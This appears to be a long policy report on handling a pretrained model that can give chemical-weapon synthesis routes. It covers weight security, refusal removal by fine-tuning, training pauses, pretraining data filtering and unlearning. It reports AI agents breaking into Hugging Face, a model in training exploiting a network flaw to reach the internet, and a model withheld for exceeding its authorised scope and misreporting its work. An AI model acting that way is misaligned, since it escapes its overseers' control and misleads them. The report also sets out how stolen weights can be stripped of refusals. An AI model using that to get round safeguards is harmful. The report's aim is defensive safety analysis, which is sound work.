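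The number of people who can use a model first rises sharply when the developer opens it to staff. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by LessWrong contributor annawang (2026), proposes that nobody inside the company use a new checkpoint, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and grow to 90. It would apply to a pretrained checkpoint that is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

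With a fixed wait, the restriction can begin before anyone has proved that a finding is serious. But ten days can easily pass without a chemist looking at the model, so for a chemical finding the developer should also require the chemists' grades before lifting the restriction.

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can also cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Finding that a model can give dangerous synthesis routes is less reason than the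 break-in was to fear what an agent will do on its own. The more likely problem is that the routes will end up in shared files and logs, where agents write much of their output and hundreds of people can search it.

Data generation is easy to overlook because nobody reads most of the output. If the checkpoint writes a million practice problems for a smaller model, some may contain the chemistry that worried the testers, and deleting the checkpoint later won't remove that chemistry from a smaller model trained on them. The simplest rule is to generate no chemistry data until the chemists have finished their assessment. Someone should still search the output, since a model can produce chemistry when asked about farming or medicine.

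Outside testers can bring knowledge that the developer lacks, and it is safer for them to work on the developer's systems than to receive a copy of the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, under stronger security controls. Its three priority areas concern agents and alignment, so a developer would have to add chemists to the evaluation team. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would provide recommended security controls to outside partners running its higher-risk tests. A developer should make those controls a condition of access to any checkpoint that may give synthesis routes.

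In customer fine-tuning, the developer keeps the weights and trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples. Those examples can weaken refusals, so refusals before fine-tuning are poor evidence that the model will refuse afterwards. Raw base-model access gives customers a model that never had refusal training. Some researchers have good reasons to want this, such as studying what pretraining alone teaches. With either service, the developer can still screen prompts and answers and can end access within hours, but customers keep any correct answers they have saved.

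### Protecting the weights

Every access restriction depends on the developer's control of the weights. Someone who copies them can run the model on rented computers, where the developer's logs and filters don't apply.

In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for a fairly complete set of controls. No employee would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would use a physical security device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval before receiving temporary access with the fewest permissions the job required. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to collect its security logs in one place, set automatic alerts on access to the weights, and plant fake weight files, which would rarely cause false alarms because nobody has an honest reason to open them.

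The developer should revoke all existing access to a flagged checkpoint and have people reapply. It also has to find the other copies, which may include backups, files on a testing cluster and files from an engineer's old experiment.

Limiting outgoing data also makes the model harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team a decent chance to notice. The limit won't stop someone from sending out a synthesis route, which fits in a few kilobytes.

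The level of security a developer needs depends on who might attack. The research organisation RAND defines five levels. A developer at the first level (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 adds organised cybercrime groups and insiders, SL4 adds ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 adds their highest-priority operations.

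For models that can help with known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. For novel weapons, it recommends roughly SL4 security. Precautions against opportunistic theft seem too weak for a checkpoint that gives working routes to a known chemical agent. The small groups most likely to want such a model probably can't break into an AI company, but they could buy or download a copy from criminals who did. SL3 is a reasonable minimum, close to the standard for smaller developers in METR's template.

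Insiders are harder to guard against. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Its 2026 recommendations for models that can automate AI research are much stricter. Anthropic wants developers of these models to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, wouldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It says developers must also account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products. A pretrained model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests has about as few restrictions as an internal tool can have, so a developer that finds its model can give synthesis routes for dangerous chemicals should adopt the same standard.

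### What refusals are worth after a theft

A stolen model still refuses dangerous requests if it was trained to, but the thief can remove the refusals with further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI had trained both models to refuse unsafe requests before publishing their weights in August 2025. After the researchers trained the larger one to comply, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They also point to "uncensored" versions of other open models that people had already published. Once one skilled person has made and published such a version, anyone can download it.

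A stolen pretrained model is only somewhat worse than a stolen aligned one, because it saves the thief the fairly easy step of removing the safety training. The difference matters most in the first days after a leak, and for people who couldn't retrain a model themselves. A pretrained model is also hard to get answers from, as OpenAI's testers found with GPT-4, so the thief loses some of the time saved. The theft of a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, would be worse than either.

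Theft also makes up a larger share of the danger at the pretrained stage. Once a product is on sale, attackers can try to trick it through its website, and the developer can stop them with refusals, filters and account checks. Before that, an outsider who wants the synthesis routes has to get the weights, and nothing else stops them once they have them. The developer should keep its security as strict after alignment training, because refusals barely slow down someone who has the weights.

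A developer can deactivate a model, as OpenAI reportedly did with an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). This stops people from running the model, but somebody can still steal the weights while they remain in storage. A developer that needs a dangerous checkpoint for its investigation should keep one encrypted copy and a backup protected the same way, and delete all other copies.

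### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An open-weight release gives everyone what a thief would otherwise have to steal, and the developer can't take it back. Evidence that justifies opening a hosted service may be too weak to justify publishing the weights. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ the harm it would do if it stayed available, $f$ the share of that harm that would happen before the developer could withdraw it, and $d$ the cost of waiting for a better test. If the better test would settle the question, waiting is worthwhile roughly when

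$$p f L > d.$$

If there is a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous, and the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, then the expected harm from an open-weight release, where $f$ is 1, is five times as bad as the delay. If the developer could shut down a hosted service after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, the expected harm would be half as bad as the delay, and the developer could reasonably go ahead. A tenth may be optimistic for chemistry, though, since the developer might not learn of the misuse until after an attack.

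Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues thought this missed the main risk, because an attacker can retrain the model before using it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and also trained versions to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They didn't publish any of these versions.

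They compared the biology version with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its High level. They also compared it with three models that anyone could download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
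| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The researchers had to retrain gpt-oss to measure what it could do, because the released version refused to answer long-form questions about biological threats and scored 0. The retrained version beat an expert baseline of about 20% on those questions but still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

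Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little to the risk from existing open models, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. But they tested biology and cybersecurity, and reported no score for help with chemical weapons, although their training material included some chemistry questions. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover chemical weapons, though a developer can use their method to test for that risk.

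Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better than they did, because they had fairly little specialist data and used simple tools. They didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it was. They also didn't continue pretraining gpt-oss on hazardous text, which might have supplied knowledge it lacked. That matters less for a checkpoint that already contains the dangerous chemical knowledge, because an attacker would only need to draw it out.

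They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases in risk add up. For a chemical finding, the developer could retrain the checkpoint for an attacker's purposes on an isolated system and have chemists compare its answers with what people can find without AI. The developer should publish the checkpoint only if the retrained model's help is still insignificant. Until then, it shouldn't publish an aligned version either, since others could remove the refusals.

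OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a follow-up to this study in 2026. Anyone repeating it would have to replace the comparison models, which all date from 2025.

### Whether to continue alignment training

A developer that has secured the checkpoint still has to decide whether to train it further. If it stops training, it still has a dangerous model that doesn't reliably refuse, and it makes no progress towards one that does. Its testers also need a helpful-only version of the model, which takes some further training to produce.

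Stopping training can also discourage testing. annawang would let a developer keep training a checkpoint during the wait, partly because a ban would give developers a reason to select fewer checkpoints for testing. The same problem could arise inside one company, where managers could schedule fewer chemistry tests if every worrying result halts an expensive run.

Continuing to train the model in the meantime has drawbacks, however. Teaching it to follow instructions makes it easier to question about chemistry, and later training in reasoning and tool use may improve its answers. Each training run also produces more checkpoints to guard. People who see the model refuse may lose interest in what it knows. If the developer later decides to retrain from cleaner data, it will have wasted the alignment work done on the old weights.

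A company that has paid to train a model will want to sell it, but it can still hold the model back. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users.

A closer precedent came from cybersecurity the month before. OpenAI had concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in the earlier Astra model, so on 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Work that met the requirements could continue.

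On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new environments. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

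OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the critical level. So OpenAI resumed training because its safeguards had improved, even though the danger was turning out to be real. A developer could likewise resume training a model after chemists had confirmed the danger, provided its security had improved enough.

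Despite the new safeguards, on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network set-up to get limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A developer that lifts a restriction needs to be able to reimpose it quickly.

The case for continuing training is stronger in chemistry than in cybersecurity. Astra could do damage by itself if it escaped, so any training run that gave it tools carried some risk. Even if a model can explain how to make a poison, a person still has to make it, and alignment training on a sealed cluster gives no outsider access to the model.

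The developer should probably go ahead with training the model to refuse dangerous requests, once it has secured the weights and set aside an untouched copy of the pretrained checkpoint for the chemists to test. It should hold back training aimed at chemistry, long reasoning or tool use until the chemists have finished. These two kinds of training can't be fully separated, because teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it more capable in practice, so the chemists should also test new checkpoints as they appear.

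The case for stopping is stronger if the finding comes partway through pretraining. The remaining data may add to the dangerous knowledge, and each week of computing makes the company less willing to start again. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal to base shared capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can track perplexity throughout pretraining to decide when to run chemistry tests, but not to predict their results, because a model may improve mainly at predicting novels or computer code.

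Pausing delays work, and rivals may not pause too. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But a delay of a few weeks is evidently bearable. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its new frontier models by six weeks, and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

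## Filtering the training data and retraining

The developer can remove the hazardous text from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Training the existing model to refuse leaves the chemical knowledge in it. If filtering works, someone who steals the new model and gets past its refusals still won't be able to get the synthesis routes from it.

The developer first traces the text that probably taught the model the chemistry, defines what counts as hazardous and scores every document against that definition. It then chooses a cutoff, replaces the documents that score above it with other text, retrains the model and repeats the chemists' tests. If the new model still gives dangerous help, the developer has to work out which step failed and repeat the process. Scoring documents takes less compute than retraining, so it makes sense to spend a lot of time on the filter before relying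 on it.

### Finding and defining the hazardous text

The obvious first step is to search the training data for the names of dangerous chemicals. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search of this kind and reports very high counts for some widely known hazardous chemicals. Most of those mentions probably have nothing to do with making weapons. Rarer terms unmistakably linked to chemical weapons appeared in substantial numbers in non-English text, so a developer that searches only English text will miss some relevant material.

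A keyword search finds the documents that contain a word, but it doesn't identify which documents the model learned from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short French phrases quoted in them. A model could learn chemistry from scattered fragments in a similar way. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer, can help narrow down which documents mattered.

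But the ability may not come from a single source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can infer general knowledge from pieces spread across their training data. It leaves open whether a dangerous ability could emerge entirely from documents that a filter had correctly passed as harmless.

Hazardous text is hard to define. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a classifier that follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. The classifier flags a conversation that links toxic chemicals to hostile use or gives usable guidance for an attack. It passes chemistry clearly meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or defence, if there is no attack guidance.

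Judging text by its purpose works reasonably well for conversations but less well for training documents, because a patent for a legitimate product can teach a model a synthesis that also has a hostile use. A filter therefore has to classify text by what a reader could do with it, whatever the writer intended. This makes a lot of ordinary chemistry a candidate for removal.

### How much a good filter misses

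Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 10 billion documents and 1 million of them are hazardous. Its filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The results are

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50{,}000 \text{ hazardous documents left in}$$

$$9{,}999{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 \approx 50{,}000{,}000 \text{ harmless documents removed.}$$

Only about one in 54 of the removed documents is hazardous.

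The fifty million false alarms are only 0.5% of the collection, but most of them will be documents that resemble the hazardous text. If the collection contains 100 million harmless chemistry documents and nearly all the false alarms are among them, the new model will lose about half of its harmless chemistry training data.

The 50,000 documents left in may also matter more than one would expect from their number. If a procedure appears in 20 documents and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one copy survives is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real misses probably cluster. For example, a filter that works poorly in some language could miss every copy of a procedure in that language.

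Lowering the cutoff removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. The developer can recover some of the harmless text by running a more accurate classifier on only the 51 million flagged documents. If that classifier keeps the flag on 98% of the hazardous documents and removes it from 90% of the harmless ones, the number of harmless documents lost falls to about 5 million, but the number of hazardous documents left in the training data rises to 69,000.

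These numbers also show why a filter's test score can mislead. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous) with recall $R$ (the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The hypothetical filter would score 0.97 on a test set that is half hazardous, but 0.04 on the full collection, where harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by about 10,000 to one. A developer should therefore test its filter on a random sample of the real collection, although the sample has to be very large to contain enough hazardous documents.

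### Anthropic's experiment with paired models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They built several classifiers to identify this text.

| Classifier | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, judges it | Moderate |
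| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges it against written rules | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Two models predict the text. If the one specialised in weapons content does much better, the document is probably harmful | Very high |
| FastText | A simple program looks at its words and word pairs | Far below that of the small language model |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely it mentions items on a list of hazardous names | Lowest |

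They had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology exam questions, and a helpful-only version of it answered questions from the WMDP exam on hazardous knowledge. On this artificial set, the prompted classifier had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. They used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole collection would have cost too much.

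They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This helps catch false alarms, but it can't reveal what the classifier missed.

The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse just because it had less training data.

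Adding name matching to the fine-tuned classifier brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step slightly increased the model's score on hazardous questions, even though that classifier had the highest F1 score in the earlier test. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

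At one cutoff, filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the accuracy above the 25% that guessing earns:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

The filtered model lost 33% of the original model's advantage over guessing, a fall of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, the share they knew fell from about 12% to about 8%.

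Correcting for chance is reasonable, because a model can't lose knowledge that it never had. But when a model starts so close to guessing, a small change in accuracy becomes a large percentage reduction. If the margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. A model that scored 70% would still score 55% after losing a third of its advantage over chance. The experiment gives no evidence that a filter would remove the same proportion from a model that knows much more.

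Filtering caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy. At more aggressive cutoffs, scores in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. The researchers don't report results for hazardous chemistry separately from biology, so the whole improvement could have come from biology.

### Deep Ignorance and relearning

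In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered model to score about 50% on the biology part of WMDP.

One study used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier could then review the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

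The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Their strong filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the term list had flagged, 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final part. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final part, removed about 5% of the documents there, and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept plenty of biology in the data.

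The filtered models did about as well as chance on a version of the test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) changed the test because models can get many answers right without knowing the subject. They report in their preprint that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Anthropic's result should be read with caution for the same reason. A model that knows no biology won't necessarily score 25%, as expected from random guessing, and part of the 2.9-point change could come from how the model picks among options rather than from what it knows.

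The most encouraging result is that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a small amount of further training. The researchers trained them on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the resistance held throughout. By their comparison, safeguards that other developers add after pretraining fail more than ten times sooner. Training on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge.

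O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think it would be harder to get good text to train on, since the WMDP exams and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. It is unclear how far this applies to chemistry. If the filter mostly removed published papers and patents, an attacker with access to a good library might replace them fairly easily.

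The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology documents, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the information. According to the preprint, this did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A developer who wants text to replace the filtered documents should probably use real, harmless science.

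The study tested models of one size on multiple-choice questions about one subject, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions. It shows that broad filtering can prevent a model of this size from learning a branch of biology, but not that the same filter would stop a much larger model from working out a chemical synthesis.

### Removing tokens instead of whole documents

A long article about industrial chemistry might contain two hazardous sentences. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just those sentences. Rathi and Radford tested token filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities.

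Researchers trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30 as much. These ratios overstate the effect, because predictions usually improve slowly as computing increases. Still, the filtered models did little better than chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their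 scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is a good sign for developers of larger models.

Rathi and Radford compared how quickly models regained medical knowledge after filtering and after RMU, an unlearning method that changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. In their largest model, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering with blank markers as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had found a gap of more than ten times with document filtering alone. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods, so a developer can't assume that any of these ratios will hold for its own model.

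Mistakes in the labels weakened the filter considerably, and even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made a clear difference. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing much more text and training a larger model, but this lowers performance in every subject. To help label their data, Rathi and Radford also used language models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use.

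They warn that the benefit of scale could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The 50,000 missed documents in the invented case would then be a serious problem.

Token filtering with blank markers can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't recognise. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and didn't noticeably refuse more of the other questions. Their document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

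Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for keeping the hazardous text and marking it with a special token during training. In their experiments, mostly in biology, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. They assume that no attacker has the weights, so their method doesn't address theft of a pretrained model.

### What is known about larger models and chemistry

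In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but that filtering out a niche topic seems not to. This is a problem for chemical weapons, which are a small topic within a large field. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

OpenAI tried filtering on a larger scale with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused its existing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in the same way. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

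Cutting a dataset in half is a weak intervention, though, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. The result suggests that mild filtering won't help much, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing nearly all of the relevant text.

The available chemistry scores don't settle the question either. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The larger gpt-oss model, whose training data OpenAI had filtered for weapons content, scored 73.3%, while the other three scored between 64.6% and 76.5%. Nobody can tell whether the filtering lowered that score without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and OpenAI had aimed the filtering mainly at biology. But the score shows that a model can still answer most of these chemistry questions after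 its developer has filtered the training data for weapons content.

| Experiment | Subject | Model size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons knowledge, with no separate chemistry score | Medium, no figure given | WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Near chance when models couldn't compare the options |
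| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, as a stand-in | Up to 1.8 billion parameters | Near chance on two medical exams |
| Wallace and colleagues | Biology | The larger gpt-oss model | No clear effect from halving some datasets |

None of these experiments compares a filtered and an unfiltered model on chemistry alone. A developer that wants to repair a dangerous chemistry model would have to run that comparison itself, and should publish the scores.

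### The disagreement between Jerry Wei and Kyle O'Brien

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided against this approach for chemical and biological weapons. He grants that it has an advantage other safeguards lack, because if a model knows nothing about a dangerous subject, it matters less whether someone tricks or steals it. But Anthropic found that removing only the text directly about these weapons had fairly small effects on what its models could do.

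Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. He isn't convinced that the reduction in risk would be worth that loss. He prefers classifiers that screen conversations, because a developer can update them when someone gets past them.

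Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, replied that outsiders need more evidence before they give up on filtering. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones. In his project, replacing the filtered documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the loss. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, which is a fair question because part of Wei's argument is a prediction about what further work would have needed.

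O'Brien's other main point is that filtering matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can reasonably debate whether filtering is worthwhile, because it can also use refusals and classifiers. Neither is reliable once a model's weights are released, so keeping the knowledge out of the weights may be the only lasting protection.

The published results conflict less than the argument suggests, and both could be right about what they measured. Anthropic's experiment found a small absolute effect, as Wei says. O'Brien's strong filter was broad, removing about one document in twelve, and it had a large effect.

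O'Brien and Wei disagree about how much useful science a broad filter destroys. O'Brien cites a fairly small model that was trained on filtered data and kept its scores on ordinary biology exams, which he describes as a college-level understanding. Wei worries about scientists who want help beyond that level. The exams don't measure whether those scientists would lose that help, and Anthropic hasn't published results showing that they would. The loss could well be greater in chemistry, because dangerous and ordinary syntheses have so much in common.

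To avoid part of the trade-off, O'Brien suggests that the developer pretrain one model on filtered data for nearly all users, then train a copy on the removed text for registered specialists. Rathi and Radford propose much the same and think that putting the knowledge back would be fairly efficient for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker. The specialist copy would be about as dangerous as the original model, so the developer would have to protect it just as strictly, but far fewer people would use it.

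Before a closed model has refusals or classifiers, its developer's position is closer to an open-weight developer's than Wei allows for. So the case for filtering depends a good deal on how likely the weights are to leak.

### Models that can look up what the filter removed

A filtered model can still use information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, with results similar to the unfiltered model's. If a model has a search tool, or if the user pastes in a paper, it may be able to use the information that its developer removed from the training data.

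This was a fairly easy test, since the answer was always in the passage. Planning a synthesis can mean combining several sources, noticing that one is wrong and filling in what they all leave out. A model trained on little of the relevant chemistry might do this badly even with good search results, though strong general chemistry might be enough to do it well.

In a footnote to the preprint, O'Brien and colleagues argue that the extra danger is limited, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. That is true of a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of the help lies in finding the right papers, understanding them and applying them to the problem. Wei expects this weakness to grow as models do more of their own research. He says Anthropic tried to filter for it too, but that this didn't give enough assurance against misuse.

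Another, more general objection is that filtering seems to add nothing. A developer needs refusals or classifiers to stop a model from looking up dangerous chemistry, and if those work, they should also stop an unfiltered model from answering from memory.

The objection is strongest for a closed model with good security, but even then a filter can help the other safeguards. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitoring system more text to examine. The objection fails if someone steals the weights. A filtered model would still be less useful to the thief than an unfiltered one. The thief could give it documents or train it further, however, and O'Brien and colleagues found that no defence they tested withstood the two combined when the documents contained the answers.

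O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could support legitimate work by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model search it only when working with trusted users. The developer could then withdraw a user's access without changing the model.

### Retraining and testing again

A developer may not have to retrain the model from scratch. Developers often add extra specialist text near the end of pretraining. If tests of earlier checkpoints show that the dangerous ability appeared only then, the developer could go back to a checkpoint from before that point and continue training on filtered data. If the ability grew steadily throughout pretraining, the developer will probably have to train a new model.

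Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and then have to repeat the run. Small pilot models reduce this risk, but their results may not hold for larger models. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that selecting educational web pages helped a model with 240 million parameters on one language task but harmed a model with 1 billion. That filter selected for quality and did not target weapons content, but the result is a good reason to try pilots of several sizes before choosing the filter's cutoff.

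The developer also has to find enough replacement text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when training data is scarce, using no quality filter can work best. If the developer has already used most of the good chemistry text it can get, each harmless document it discards will hurt the new model more. It shouldn't replace those documents with chemistry text written by the dangerous model.

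The new model then needs all the tests the old one had. Chemistry should have its own score, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports results on the 408 WMDP chemistry questions separately from those on biology and cybersecurity. With so few questions, a 2.9-point drop like the one Anthropic measured would be hard to distinguish from chance.

An exam score alone can't show that the retraining worked, so chemists should also question a helpful-only version of the new model, with and without a search tool. They should compare its answers with the old model's. The developer should also train an isolated copy on relevant chemistry to see how quickly the ability returns. It should decide what would count as success before it sees any of these results.

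For a closed model under tight security, retraining immediately may not be worth the cost. The developer could keep the existing model restricted, rely on other safeguards and use the filter for its next model, which it was going to train anyway. If the developer planned to release the model with open weights, it has far fewer other safeguards to rely on, and successful retraining may be the only way to publish the model.

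## Removing knowledge from a trained model, or confining it in advance

A developer that can't afford to retrain its model can try unlearning, which changes the existing weights so that the model loses particular knowledge. The developer needs a forget set of hazardous chemistry and a retain set of examples of what the model should still do well. It then fine-tunes the model to do badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for pretraining.

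Right after unlearning, a model often scores badly on a hazardous-knowledge exam. But a modest amount of further training usually restores much of the knowledge, so unlearning is more useful as a temporary measure than as a permanent fix. More durable methods exist, but the developer has to choose most of them before pretraining starts.

### How unlearning works

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Pretraining lowers the model's prediction loss on its text, and gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set while ordinary training continues on the retain set. If $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the losses on the two sets, the training minimises

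$$L_R - \lambda L_F,$$

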